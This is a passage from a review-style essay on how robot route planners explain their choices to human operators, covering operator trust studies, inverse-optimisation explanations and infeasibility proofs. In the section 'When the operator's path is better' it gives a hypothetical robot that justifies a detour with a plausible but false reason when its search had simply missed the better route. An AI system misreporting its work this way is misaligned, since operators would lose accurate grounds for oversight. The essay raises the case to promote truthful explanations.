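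The reason-and-time group had the lowest overall workload scores in both experiments, though not significantly so, whereas an overwhelmed group would probably have found the task more demanding. In the first experiment, its members also reported less time pressure and frustration than the reason group. They were better at answering questions about objects they had passed, which suggests that they had attention to spare. Wright and colleagues suggest that these participants were watching their surroundings at the expense of the route decisions, which may be true but is a different problem from having too much to take in.

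Physical measures did not show overload either. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, but their size did not differ significantly between groups in the first experiment, and in the second they were smaller on average in the two groups that received reasons. The number and length of fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one point) did not differ reliably in either experiment. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload*, argue that adding the time increased effort. However, the 2017 report lists average effort ratings for the first experiment of 76 with the bare notice, 71 with the reason, and 72 with the reason and time.

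Overload is more plausible in the second experiment, where one message could list three hazards, each with a weight and an age, than in the first, where the extra detail was a single number. In the second experiment, the reason-and-time group spotted about 40 targets in the camera feeds, compared with 48 in the reason group, a difference just short of significance.

Decision times do not show clearly whether reasons make operators check more or less. The researchers had planned to treat unusually fast decisions as a possible sign of complacency. But in the first experiment, the reason group wrongly accepted the fewest proposals and was also the fastest when it did so, taking about 6 seconds compared with about 8 in the other two groups.

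### Other explanations

The problem may have been that participants did not know what the time meant. Wright and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and list the lack of instructions as a limitation. If RoboLeader's information was four hours old, a participant could reasonably ignore it or assume that the hazard was still there because nobody had updated the report.

The spread of scores fits this explanation. In the first experiment, 12 people got all 18 decisions right, and half of them were in the reason-and-time group. But that group also included most of the people who received reasons and accepted more than half of the wrong proposals. The time information may have helped people who found a use for it and misled others. If so, making the message clearer might require adding information, such as a note that the commander had updated the report since RoboLeader received it.

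Participants in the first experiment may have accepted wrong proposals because doing so was often sensible. The instructions described the detour as at least as safe as the planned road, so wrongly accepting it put the convoy in no more danger, while wrongly rejecting it drove the convoy into a hazard. Anyone who had missed the commander's message therefore had a good reason to accept. Some of the behaviour scored as complacent may have been caution.

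This matters for any robot whose operator accepts most of its proposals. Judging whether she is complacent requires knowing how serious each kind of mistake would be and what she could have checked. If she lets a robot take an unnecessary detour through a corridor, she wastes a little battery if the corridor is empty, but makes a much worse mistake if contractors are working there.

Reasons also helped some people more than others. In the second experiment, a questionnaire measured each participant's tendency to rely too much on automation. With a bare notice, people with high and low scores rejected about as many wrong proposals. With reasons, those with low scores rejected more. So reasons may mainly help people who are already inclined to check, and do less for those who rely too much on automation, who are the operators a safety engineer worries about most.

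### Better decisions, lower trust

After the missions, participants rated their trust in RoboLeader and its usability. In the first experiment, the reason group made the best decisions but gave the lowest ratings on both measures. This group trusted RoboLeader significantly less than the reason-and-time group did, but not significantly less than the bare-notice group did. RoboLeader was equally reliable for everyone, so the ratings must have reflected something else, perhaps how often participants noticed its mistakes.

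Users gave lower ratings to the version that measurably improved decisions the most, so a company that let them choose their favourite would probably have rejected it. This suggests that satisfaction is a poor test of an explanation.

Falling trust doesn't prove success either. In the second experiment, trust was almost the same in all three groups and lower than in the first experiment. People who saw hazards on the detour apparently doubted RoboLeader more, and they rejected many good proposals. A trust score is hard to interpret without knowing which proposals people accepted and which of those were right.

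### Why other experiments disagree

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments that gave people more or less information about an automated system's workings. They found a generally positive trend. When people responded to proposals or supervised a system and could intervene, transparency tended to improve their awareness and performance without adding to their workload. But the results varied a good deal between tasks and displays.

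Some of the variation comes from what people had to do. In six of the experiments, they responded to proposals, as with RoboLeader. In two of these, for example, more information led them to accept more correct proposals and reject more incorrect ones. In another six, they only monitored the system. One of these, on an autonomous squad member, found little effect on how well people spotted targets around them, which isn't surprising because a robot's reason for choosing a route doesn't help people see those targets.

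The location of the information matters too. The review includes three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear control-room operators. When the displays showed what the automation was doing next to the equipment it controlled, operators responded faster to problems and found the task less complex. In the third experiment, an agent ran much of the plant and separate screens showed its activities. Operators then detected fewer deviations in the plant and made fewer checks of their own. Perhaps the extra screens took their attention away from the plant, or perhaps the detail about the agent's work reassured them. Either would be a reason to put a robot's explanations on the map its operator already uses, beside the sensor data that could contradict them.

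The second experiment with these operators offers a rare comparison between a status report and an explanation. The operators reported better awareness of the situation when the automation announced both what had failed and why, but not when it announced only what had failed. They rated their own awareness, which weakens this evidence. Van de Merwe and colleagues point out that the questionnaire may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself. In a different experiment in the review, transparency improved participants' scores on questions that tested their awareness, but not their own ratings of it.

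In all 17 experiments, each version of the display added information to the previous one, so the fullest version was also the most crowded. This makes RoboLeader's results hard to interpret. If the fullest version worked badly, the cause could be the amount of information or the item the researchers added last. A better design would compare messages of the same length, for example one with a reason the operator can check and one with a detail she cannot use.

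Workload seems to be less of a problem than one might expect, since only two of the experiments found an increase. In one, people's eyes rested longer on displays with more symbols. In the other, the researchers attributed the increase to the extra text people had to read. These experiments provide little evidence about the workload of an operator who supervises ten robots and receives reasons from all of them.

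Reliability may explain more of the disagreement. RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time, so participants saw two mistakes in every mission. Participants misused Gegoff and colleagues' more reliable adviser more, even when it showed its reasoning, and operators could also misuse a robot that has been right for months.

Reasons also prevent fewer bad decisions when the robot is rarely wrong. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are wrong. At the rates in RoboLeader's first experiment, operators would accept about five of the wrong proposals if the robot only announced them, and about two if it also gave reasons. Preventing three bad decisions could be well worth the effort if each might cause a radiation leak. But operators would have to read the other 990 reasons as carefully as those 10, and nobody in these experiments had to stay alert for nearly that long.

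### Students and simulated danger

The participants in both RoboLeader experiments came from a university recruitment system, were about 21 on average, and received $15 an hour or course credit. They trained for about an hour and a half and had to score at least 90 per cent on tests of their tasks before starting, so they knew how to use the controls. But they had no experience of real convoys, and nobody would get hurt if they chose badly. Soldiers might check RoboLeader's proposals more carefully because lives depended on them, or less carefully if they had already used it successfully for a year.

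The researchers excluded three people who fell asleep during the first experiment and two who fell asleep during the second. This is normal in a laboratory, but it means the averages cover only people who stayed awake, while a real control room would also have to cope with operators who fall asleep.

The simulation also made the task easier by pausing once a participant had acknowledged a proposal and resuming only after they made a decision. The experiments therefore did not test what happens when a vehicle keeps moving while its operator reads the reason. Someone supervising a drone may have to choose between reading the message and stopping the aircraft, and an explanation that takes five extra seconds to read could be useless.

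These limits are common. Twelve of the 17 experiments in the review used people who were not experts in the task, typically students or local residents. Only four used experts, and two of those counted ordinary drivers as experts on cars. The smallest experiment had 10 participants, and van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution about results from the small samples.

Even taken at face value, the RoboLeader results give little support for relying on the operator as the final safeguard. Participants who were given a reason still accepted 19 per cent of the wrong proposals in the first experiment and 15 per cent in the second, although they knew that RoboLeader made mistakes and had the information to catch every one. If a single wrong route could kill someone, the robot also needs a safeguard that works even when the operator approves that route.

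## Explaining a route that looks worse than another

The reasons RoboLeader gave were hazards on the road ahead, which help an operator decide whether to leave a route. When a robot picks a path that looks worse on her map, she may want to know more specifically why it didn't take the shorter one she expected. Software can answer by working out what would have to be different for the robot to choose her path.

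### Finding the smallest change

A planner uses the weights on a map to find the path with the lowest total weight. An inverse shortest path problem starts with a path, and the task is to find weights that would give that path the lowest total. Brandão, Coles and Magazzeni (2021), in *Explaining Path Plan Optimality*, used this to explain planned paths. The user draws the path she expected, and the software finds the smallest change to the map that would make her path the best one.

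The software treats the map as points joined by edges. Let w(u,v) be the present cost of the edge from point u to point v, w′(u,v) its new cost, and p′ the path the user expected. The software also gives every point v a number d(v), called its potential. It then looks for potentials and new costs, none of them negative, that

- make the total change, the sum of |w′(u,v) − w(u,v)| over all edges, as small as possible
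- satisfy d(v) − d(u) ≤ w′(u,v) on every edge
- satisfy d(v) − d(u) = w′(u,v) on every edge of p′.

This works because the differences d(v) − d(u) along any path from start to goal add up to d(goal) − d(start), since each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Every path therefore has a total edge weight of at least d(goal) − d(start), and p′ has exactly that weight, so no path has a lower weight than p′. The problem is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly.

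The explanation is the set of edges whose costs changed. If the software had to lower the cost of only one corridor, that corridor's cost is why the operator's path ranked lower. Other parts of the map may also have high costs, but the operator doesn't need to hear about them.

### A corridor with radiation

Suppose a robot can reach a valve along a 40-metre corridor or by a 70-metre detour. It counts 1 per metre for distance on either route and adds 2 per metre in the corridor for radiation. The corridor's total is 40 × 3 = 120 and the detour's is 70 × 1 = 70, so the robot takes the detour. The routes would tie if the corridor's total fell from 120 to 70, which is 70 ÷ 40 = 1.75 per metre. Both conditions then hold, with d(start) = 0 and d(goal) = 70. Below 1.75 per metre, the robot would take the corridor.

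An operator can't do much with "1.75 per metre", because the figure mixes distance with radiation. If the radiation part is proportional to the dose rate, it has to fall from 2 to 0.75, a drop of 62.5 per cent. The robot could then send her this message:

"I took the 70-metre detour because of radiation in the 40-metre corridor. I would use the corridor if the dose rate there were two-thirds lower than my map shows."

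She can check that. If a team removed the source yesterday, she knows that the map is out of date and that the robot should go back to the corridor.

But this message doesn't follow from the mathematics alone. Raising the detour's cost from 70 to 120 is also a change of 50, and so is lowering the corridor's by 20 and raising the detour's by 30. An operator told that the detour "would have to cost more" would learn nothing about radiation.

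A road navigation method in *Why is My Route Different Today?* (Schild, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to avoid this problem. It gives each stretch of road two costs, one for an empty road and one for current traffic, and requires any new cost to lie between them. It starts with empty roads and adds back just enough traffic to make the suggested route the best. In the paper's Seattle example, traffic on a single bridge explains a long route along the I-90 highway. For the robot, radiation replaces traffic. The corridor's cost is 40 without radiation and 120 with it, while the detour's is 70 either way, so only the corridor's cost can change. The threshold is again 70, or 1.75 per metre.

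This method also doesn't require the user to draw a path, which an operator in a hurry may not have time to do. Schild and colleagues tested it on road maps of Washington State and the German state of Baden-Württemberg. When they added small delays along nine paths per journey, the median explanation was about a tenth as long as the list of delayed segments, though one was more than 90 per cent as long. They measured the length of the explanations but did not test whether drivers understood them.

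### Stairs, streets and open country

Brandão, Coles and Magazzeni worked with maps that label each patch of ground "easy" or "hard", at 1 and 8 cost units per metre. To explain a route, their software changes these labels instead of the costs. On a map of a Barcelona campus, the planner sent an imagined robot around a building when a user might have expected it to take the stairs. The explanation was that the 14 patches making up two staircases would have to be labelled easy for the planner to choose the stairs.

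Labels make the problem harder because a patch can't be halfway between easy and hard. A general-purpose method that searched through possible maps took 49 minutes to find those 14 changes. The researchers' method took half a second. It changes the map just enough for the expected path to beat the current best one, then plans again. If a new path comes out best, the method adds it to the list of paths to beat and repeats the process until the expected path is the best.

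They tested the explanations on 19 people who had used or developed planning algorithms for more than a year. Six times on each of two maps, participants guessed which of two paths was faster, then saw the right answer and an explanation. Each person saw two of three kinds of explanation: the difference in travel time, one smallest set of map changes, or all the smallest sets.

| | Median share of correct guesses | Median confidence in being able to change the map to get a desired path (1–7) |
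|---|---|---|
| Difference in travel time | 65% | 3 |
| One set of map changes | 80% | 6 |
| All equally small sets | 65% | 5.5 |

Random guessing would give 50 per cent. Only 12 or 13 people saw each kind, so the differences could easily be due to chance, but it is plausible that a long list of alternatives confused people. One question in the study had 27 equally good answers. A robot that picks one of them should pick one the operator can check.

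Sometimes no relabelling can make the expected path the best, for instance because it is far too long. The software then offers a similar path and explains why that one was not the best. An engineer who tried to tune a robot's costs to the favourite routes of five operators could face a related problem. *Jointly Recovering Destination Attractiveness and Spatial Preference Segments from Observed Tours* (2026), a study of travel behaviour, reports that often no set of costs makes every observed path the shortest, because travellers have different preferences.

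Alsheeb and Brandão (2023), in *Towards Explainable Road Navigation Systems*, applied the inverse method to streets in central London. Their software can explain that the expected route was not chosen because one named street is closed and another is one-way, which a driver can readily understand. It can also answer "why not through this point?", which is easier to ask but harder to answer because many paths go through any given point. Using the shortest of these paths produced an explanation with 11 changes. Searching other paths for twenty seconds reduced this to 4, but one of the four was that a major street, the Strand, was *not* closed. This is correct, since closing the Strand would have favored the other route, but few drivers would accept it as a reason.

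Explanations of off-road routes can't rely on street names, and the same slope may be easy for one vehicle and impassable for another. *Why Did My Robot Choose This Path?* (2024), from Graz University of Technology, combines inverse optimisation with data on terrain, surroundings and the robot's abilities, so that a route can be explained by a climb or an obstacle. In a short user study, the explanations helped people understand how the system planned.

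### Contrasting two aims

The inverse method shows the operator where on the map the reason lies, but she may only need to know that the robot's aim differs from the one she assumed. *Toward Natural Explanations for a Robot's Navigation Plans* (Korpan and Epstein, 2018) presents a simpler method for this, called Why-Plan. It assumes that the person wants the shortest path, while the robot also aims to avoid crowds. The software makes one plan for each aim, then scores both plans on both aims.

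In one example, the robot's path was 9.6 units longer than the shortest path but scored 6,729 points better on crowding. The software converts such differences into words using ranges that people set in advance. The robot then says that there may be "a somewhat shorter way" but that its own is "a lot less crowded". For the robot avoiding radiation, the detour is 30 metres longer but scores 50 points better on the robot's own measure.

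Why-Plan took an average of 5 milliseconds to produce each of 3,327 explanations while a simulated robot drove to 40 destinations in an office. Korpan and Epstein had not yet tested it on people. Its explanations also depend on an assumption about what the person wants. If an operator expected the corridor because she thought it was the safer route, an explanation about length would not address her concern.

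The Why-Plan sentence usefully includes what the robot gave up. The explanations in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026), built for a ship's collision-avoidance system, leave this out. The software compares the proposed manoeuvre with an alternative on several criteria, such as collision risk and deviation from course, but reports only the one on which the proposal has the biggest advantage. It states this in terms navigators use, such as how close the ships will come. This keeps the message short, but a supervisor deciding whether to overrule the system also needs to know where the alternative was better.

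In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026) showed 20 people four planning problems, including one about delivery trucks, and asked why an added restriction made a plan slower or impossible. Of the 160 answers, 123 gave a cause and 37 only described the difference. For a robot's route, "the detour is longer" would be a description, and "there is radiation in the corridor" would be a cause.

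The researchers also tested each reason by removing it from the problem and planning again. About 60 per cent of the reasons accounted for the whole difference between the plans, and 18 per cent accounted for none of it. People's explanations are therefore a better guide to the form of a robot's message than to its accuracy. Krarup and colleagues recommend reasons whose removal makes the two plans cost the same without changing the cost of the original plan. Lowering the corridor's cost to 1.75 per metre meets this condition, since both routes then cost 70. Removing the radiation altogether would go too far, because the corridor would then cost 40 and the robot would no longer choose the detour.

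### When the operator's path is better

In the cases so far, the robot has had a good reason for its path, at least by its own measure. But its planner may have missed a better path, especially if it samples possible movements at random or improves on a first guess that may have been poor.

*Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning* (Brandão, Canal and colleagues, 2021) shows how to tell the two cases apart. Motion planners work out the movements of a whole robot, including any arms. When the operator supplies the path she expected, the software first checks whether it breaks a constraint, for instance by hitting something. If it does, the software looks for a similar path that is allowed and asks whether she meant that one. It then scores the operator's path and compares the score with that of the planner's path. This is easy even when finding a good path is hard, because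 the operator has already supplied one to score.

| Operator's path, by the robot's own costs | What the robot can truthfully tell her |
|---|---|
| Costs more | Which costs make it worse |
| Costs the same | Either path would do |
| Costs less | The search missed it, and the robot can switch |

Suppose the corridor's cost has fallen to 1.5 per metre, for a total of 60, and the map shows this, but the planner ran out of time and returned the 70-point detour. The corridor still contains radiation, so "I avoided radiation" would sound reasonable. It would be a false explanation, though, because the corridor is the better route by the robot's own costs. An accurate message would be, "Your route is better by my own measure, but my search missed it. Shall I switch?"

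The comparison has to come before the inverse method, which can otherwise hide the mistake. If the corridor is the lowest-cost path of all, the inverse method finds that nothing needs to change, and this empty answer reveals the problem. But if a third route costs 55, the inverse method will report that the corridor's cost must fall by 5 points. That explains why the corridor isn't the best route, but an operator could mistake it for an explanation of why the robot took a detour that costs 70. Why-Plan has a similar limitation, since it assumes that the robot's plan is at least as good as the person's on the robot's own measure.

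The software can find out why the planner missed a path by rerunning the planner under different conditions. In one simulation by Brandão, Canal and colleagues, a robot had to get past a table to reach a shelf. The planner had 10 seconds and sent the robot round one side, while the imagined user expected the other. With more time, the planner found a path like the user's after about 30 seconds, so the explanation was that its time limit had been too short. The operator can switch routes as soon as the robot has compared their costs, without waiting for this second search, and the maintainer can read about the time limit later.

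The researchers showed four explanations from their simulations to 29 roboticists, whose median satisfaction was 6 out of 7 for each kind. The roboticists gave their usual planners a median of 4 for explaining failures, but they rated those planners from memory, so this wasn't a direct comparison. Three of them also wanted to know why the other path took longer to find, for example whether it went through a narrow gap.

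*How experts explain motion planner output* (Brandão, Canal and colleagues, 2021) probably describes the same group of experts, since the number of people, their experience and the examples all match. The researchers told the experts to assume that a planner had returned path A although path B was the best, and asked why. The experts suggested a bad first guess, too few samples, the choice of cost weights, and chance. Some suggested that A had a lower cost or was safer, although they had been told that B was the best. They may have been thinking of a different measure, but their answers show how easily people find merits in whatever path a machine has chosen. A message template that always began "I chose this route because it is…" would likewise attribute merits to any route the robot chose.

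When asked what typically goes wrong, the experts mostly talked about the algorithm. They talked more about the problem itself, such as how close an object was or how cluttered the room was, when asked which explanations would be useful. This makes a planner's mistake awkward to explain to an operator, because the true reason lies in the algorithm. The operator doesn't need the details, but the message must not attribute the mistake to an object in the room instead.

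Explaining a route is even harder with several robots, because a path that is bad for one can be good for the group. For *Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning*, Brandao, Mansouri and colleagues (2022) interviewed four specialists from warehousing, mining and computer games, then gave a questionnaire to ten experts. To explain why a robot didn't take a certain path, one of their prototypes forces the robot to take it and replans for all the robots. If the new plan is worse overall, that is the reason, and if it is equally good, the planner chose the original path by chance. Another prototype finds the priority the robot would have needed to get the other path. The experts added that, for some planners, the answer could be "because the planner is sub-optimal". Several also wanted explanations to include chains of events, such as one robot's wait delaying a second, which then delays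 a third.

Comparing costs shows only that the robot's path scores better than the operator's, so the robot shouldn't call its path the best available. The comparison can't reveal an outdated map or a badly chosen cost for radiation, since both scores depend on them. It also can't be made unless the operator suggests a path.

One alternative is to show her the search itself. Zou and Borst (2025), in *Algorithmic transparency in path planning*, displayed planners' inner workings to 40 non-experts at six levels of detail. With more detail, people understood the algorithms better and felt more confident in their understanding. A display like this could reveal that the search never reached the corridor. But some levels of detail confused people, especially when an algorithm did something they didn't expect, which is when an operator would look at the display.

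### Does every detour need a reason?

A robot that explained every detour would also report trivial ones, such as going two metres around a puddle. Jose and colleagues tested their ship explanations on four experienced officers, who watched videos of four encounters and accepted or declined each proposed manoeuvre. All four accepted both manoeuvres that involved a single other ship. One barely read the explanation in the first encounter because the reason was obvious from the ship's path. Another thought explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were around. The officers' ratings suggested that the explanations also added to their workload. The study had only four participants, who could pause and rewind the video, so its findings are not conclusive, but the researchers' suggestion of giving explanations on demand seems sensible.

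An explanation that compares the system's options can't address every objection the officers had. In one encounter with several ships, three of the four officers declined the manoeuvre because they wanted to contact the other vessels and agree on a different one that broke a collision rule. The system could not communicate with other ships, so comparing its own options would not have addressed their reason for declining.

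An operator who is watching another robot may not notice an odd route, and so may not ask the reason for it. The robot could report every change of route briefly, but add an unprompted reason only when the new route exceeds the expected one by an agreed margin, such as 25 per cent in length or two minutes in time. The 70-metre detour is 75 per cent longer than the corridor, so the robot would give a reason for it, but not for a 44-metre route, which is 10 per cent longer.

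The margin should be measured in something the operator can see, such as length or time, rather than in the robot's costs. By those costs, the detour is 42 per cent better than the corridor, so a margin based on them would never trigger a message. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* traces the need for an explanation to a mismatch between the robot's plan and the one the person expected. *Towards Probabilistic Planning of Explanations for Robot Navigation* (2024) gives an example with a similar trigger, in which a robot librarian explains itself to a visitor because it is running late.

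The robot should also give a reason when the choice of route involves certain areas, such as a passage where contractors are working, whatever the extra length or time. It should do the same when two routes score almost equally. If the corridor scored 72 and the detour 70, a small error in the map could reverse the choice, and the operator might have better information about the site than the robot.

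The robot needs a separate threshold for reporting its planner's mistakes. Engineers often accept a path within a few per cent of the best because finding the best one takes too long, and an operator doesn't need to hear about each small shortfall. The robot can log these for the maintainer. If it discovers halfway through a detour that it missed a much better route, it should tell the operator without being asked, since she may still have time to turn it round.

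## When no path exists: what a robot can prove and what it should say

Sometimes a robot's planner returns no route, so the operator has nothing to compare with her own. "No path exists" is a stronger claim than "I found none in the time allowed", and many planners can support only the second.

Such planners sample positions at random, discard those in which the robot would hit something, and link the rest wherever the robot can move directly from one to another. A chain of links from the start to the goal gives the planner a path. Given enough time, the planner will find a path if one exists. Otherwise, the search can go on forever, so engineers set a time limit. Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto (2025), in *An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach for Motion Planning Infeasibility*, point out that reaching this limit does not prove that the goal is unreachable.

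Random samples rarely land in narrow gaps, so sampling planners are most likely to miss paths that run through them. Thomas and colleagues altered three scenes so that a robot arm could barely reach its goal. A common sampling planner took an average of about 3, 40 and 120 seconds to find a path in the three scenes. With a one-minute limit, it could easily have failed in the third scene even though a path existed.

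Confusing "no path exists" with "no path found" can be dangerous. An operator who reads "no path exists" may send a worker into a contaminated room to do the job by hand, when another two minutes of searching would have got the robot there. If the robot has proved that no path exists but reports only "no path found", the operator may keep extending the search while the robot's battery runs down.

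### A barrier between start and goal

Suppose a round robot 0.60 m wide has to inspect a pump in a back room. The only way into the back room is through an anteroom, which has two doors to the corridor. The first doorway is 0.55 m wide. The second is wide enough, but a safety rule forbids robots from using it because it is an emergency exit.

An infeasibility proof is a closed barrier between the start and the goal, made up entirely of positions the robot cannot or may not occupy. The robot's centre must stay at least 0.30 m from any wall, so it needs an opening at least 0.60 m wide. The first doorway is only 0.55 m wide, so the centre cannot occupy any position in it. The safety rule excludes every position in the second doorway, and the walls complete the barrier. Any route to the pump would have to cross this barrier, so no permitted route exists.

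The barrier lies in what roboticists call configuration space, which has one dimension for each number needed to describe the robot's position. A round robot on a flat floor needs two. A robot whose heading matters needs three, and an arm needs one per joint. Researchers have found barriers in several ways:

- Thomas and colleagues divide the space into a grid and assume at first that every cell is free. Their software tests cells at random, marks those where the robot would collide, and checks whether the marked cells already separate start from goal. If an arm's second link hits something, the software also marks every cell with the same first two joint angles, because moving the later joints wouldn't help.
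- Li and Dantam (2024), in *Scaling Motion Planning Infeasibility Proofs*, run a sampling planner and train a classifier to separate the positions it has connected to the start (or goal) from all the others. The boundary between the two groups is a candidate barrier. The software divides this boundary into small pieces and checks them for collisions. If it finds a gap, it returns the free positions to the planner and tries again.
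- Rath, Jindal and Thomas (2026), in *Towards Kinematic Actionable Infeasibility Detection in Motion Planning*, draw a straight line from start to goal, note where it enters and leaves obstacles, and trace the obstacles' edges from those points. Their software records which obstacle it is following, so it can name the ones that make up the barrier.

The table gives the range of average times for each method to prove that no path exists.

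| Dimensions | Grid | Learned boundary | Traced edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3–5 s | – | – |
| 4 | 1–136 s | – | 3–7 s |
| 5 | 6–364 s | 8–22 s | 82–261 s |
| 6 | 5–14 s* | 58–59 s | out of memory |
| 7 | 15–46 s* | – | – |

*These proofs needed only three dimensions, because the arm's third link was what could not get past.

The times are only roughly comparable because the scenes differed and the grid method ran on a laptop CPU, while the other two used graphics processors. Still, a wheeled robot with a known map could probably prove within seconds that no path exists, while an arm with six joints might need a minute or more. Thomas and colleagues suggest running a planner and a proof method side by side and stopping both as soon as one succeeds. If neither succeeds in time, the robot should report that it doesn't know whether a path exists.

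These proofs can also be wrong if the software examines the space too coarsely. If the first doorway were 0.62 m wide, the robot would fit with 2 cm to spare, but a grid with a point every 5 cm might have none in that 2 cm strip. The software would then wrongly conclude that the doorway was impassable. Rath and colleagues show that their own method makes this kind of mistake at a coarse setting. A coarse grid can also indicate a path where none exists. Thomas and colleagues' grid did this with steps of 30 degrees for a two-jointed arm that could not reach its goal, but gave the right answer with steps of 10 degrees.

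Testing such methods is difficult because researchers need scenes in which they know that no path exists. Thomas and colleagues and Rath and colleagues both checked their scenes by running a sampling planner for about 30 minutes without finding a path. This is strong evidence but not proof, since a longer run might find one.

For the pump, the robot could report:

"My map shows no permitted route to the pump. The first doorway, the rule on the second door and the walls together block access to it."

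### A simpler problem that is already unsolvable

A barrier proves that the robot cannot get through, but it may involve every wall in the building. Another approach is to remove details until only those that matter are left. *Why Couldn't You do that?* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2019) developed this for planners that work with facts, such as "the rover is at site 4", and actions, such as "drive to site 5", rather than with shapes.

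The method works because removing obstacles and conditions can only make a problem easier. If the simplified problem has no solution, the full problem has none either. The software looks for the simplest version that is still unsolvable, then goes back to an even simpler version that has solutions. From the solvable version, it extracts the subgoals that every solution must achieve, in order. It then tests these subgoals in the unsolvable version and reports the first one the robot can't achieve, along with the facts that the person may not have known.

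For the pump, the software could leave out the furniture, the battery and everything else except the two doors. With only the width of the first doorway, the problem is solvable, because the robot can use the second door. With only the safety rule, it can use the first. With both, the robot can't get in. The robot could then report:

"Even with a full battery and nothing in my way, I could not get into the anteroom. The first doorway is too narrow for me, and a safety rule bars robots from using the second door."

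This proof is short, and because it depends on only a few facts, it remains valid when other facts change, such as when somebody moves a cabinet or replaces the battery.

Sreedharan and colleagues asked crowd workers which form of these explanations they preferred after reading a dialogue about delivering a package. Of 39 people with valid answers, 95 per cent preferred an explanation built around the unreachable subgoal to a list of three failed plans. In a second test with 60 valid answers, about three-quarters chose an explanation that included the subgoal over one that showed only how a single plan failed. Many liked having both. The tests did not measure whether the explanations led to better decisions.

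The average time to produce an explanation ranged from under a second for lift problems to about six minutes for planetary rover problems. The researchers made each test problem unsolvable by forbidding a subgoal that every solution needed. This suits a method that looks for such subgoals, and real failures may not fit it as well.

### A place that every route must pass

Plans can also fail because of something that changes continuously, such as battery charge. Hybrid systems combine such quantities with separate steps. In *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems*, Sarwar and Ray (2025) explain failures in these systems by finding the places every plan must visit and reporting the first one the robot can't reach.

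Their software first ignores the battery and lists every route from start to goal up to a maximum number of steps. It then finds the longest sequence of places that all the routes visit in the same order. Finally, it takes the battery into account and checks whether the robot can reach each place in turn.

In one example, a rover on a grid of 25 cells starts in cell 11 with 10 units of charge. It has to collect soil in cell 1 and rock in cell 14 before driving to its base in cell 25. Every route visits cells 6, 1, 2, 3, 8, 13 and 14 in that order. Crossing an ordinary cell uses 1 unit, a sampling cell 2 and a slope 3. Cells 11, 6, 1, 2 and 3 therefore use 1 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 8 units, which leaves 2 when the rover enters cell 8. Cell 8 is a slope and needs 3, so the software reports cell 13 as the first place the rover can't reach. An engineer can work out from this that the two slopes, cells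 3 and 8, use too much charge.

The method scales poorly to long routes because the number of routes it has to list grows quickly with the step limit. When Sarwar and Ray raised the rover's limit from 12 steps to 20, the number of routes rose from 3 to 34,361 and the memory required rose from 7.5 to 472 megabytes, though the explanation still took less than 4 seconds. On a warehouse grid of 100 cells, raising the limit from 12 steps to 15 increased the time from 4 to 25 seconds.

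The step limit also affects what the explanation means. In a smaller warehouse, the software found six unavoidable places with a limit of 12 steps but only four with a limit of 17, because longer routes could avoid the other two. A robot using the lower limit should therefore report "every route of up to 12 steps passes here", not "every route passes here". In two of the other test systems, all routes shared only the start and the goal, so the explanation gave no more information than "I can't reach the goal".

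Alternatives cause this problem, and the two doors are an example. Neither door is unavoidable, because a route needs only one of them. The robot could report:

"Every route to the pump passes through the anteroom, and I can't reach the anteroom."

This is true, but it tells the operator only where the routes fail. She still has to find out why.

Sarwar's doctoral thesis, *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2025, put online in 2026), covers this method alongside several others. Planning for hybrid systems is undecidable in general, so no program can settle every case. When a planner fails, the problem may have no solution, or it may be one that the planner could never settle. Sarwar proposes asking a narrower question, such as whether any plan exists within a set number of steps. Software can often answer that, but the robot should report the limit with the answer.

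### The smallest change that would help

To decide what to do next, the operator needs to know what would have to change, and none of these answers includes that. The software described in the previous section finds the smallest map change that would make her route the best one. Here the change has to make a route possible at all.

Thomas and colleagues describe two versions of this problem. One is to find the fewest obstacles to remove, and the other is to find the least distance to move them. Software typically finds the fewest by dividing the space along the obstacles' edges and searching for the route that crosses the fewest obstacles. Both problems are NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly, and they become impractical to solve with many obstacles or joints. Rath and colleagues' software takes an alternative approach that needs less computation. If people remove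 the obstacles it names, and repeat the process if necessary, a path will eventually open. But they may move more than they need to. In one of the paper's examples, the software names two obstacles although removing either would be enough.

Sarwar's thesis instead uses irreducible infeasible sets to find conflicts between constraints. These are groups of constraints that cannot all hold together, but could if any one were dropped. On the route through the first doorway, the conflicting facts are that the robot is 0.60 m wide and the opening is 0.55 m. Dropping either removes the conflict, so someone could widen the doorway or send a narrower robot. An operator who thought the doorway was 0.70 m wide would also learn that the robot is using a different width.

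Counting changes is a poor way to choose between them. Widening the doorway and suspending the safety rule are each one change, and suspending the rule is far quicker, so software that minimised effort would recommend it every time. But the rule is there to keep an emergency exit clear. A better message would include the reason for the rule and who can lift it:

"I could reach the pump through the second door, but robots are not allowed to use it because it is an emergency exit. The site supervisor can authorise an exception. The first doorway is 5 cm too narrow."

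Answers of this kind are still uncommon. In *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, a survey of explanation in systems that reason with symbols, Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) found that most methods explain why something happened or why something else did not, and that few explain how to get a better result.

### What kept an activity off the Mars rover's schedule

NASA's Perseverance rover mission offers a real example, although the problem is finding times for activities rather than a path through space. Scientists submit a list of activities, and a scheduler looks for a time for each one. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes Crosscheck, a tool that shows mission planners why the scheduler left an activity out.

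The scheduler can fail even when a solution exists. It places activities in order of priority and never moves one it has placed, because reconsidering its choices would take too long on the rover's slow computer. Suppose the rover is free from 9 to 12, and an important one-hour activity could happen at any time but preferably at 10. The scheduler puts it at 10. A less important two-hour activity then doesn't fit, although it would if the first one moved to 9. Crosscheck can show why this scheduler left the activity out, but not whether a more thorough one could have included it.

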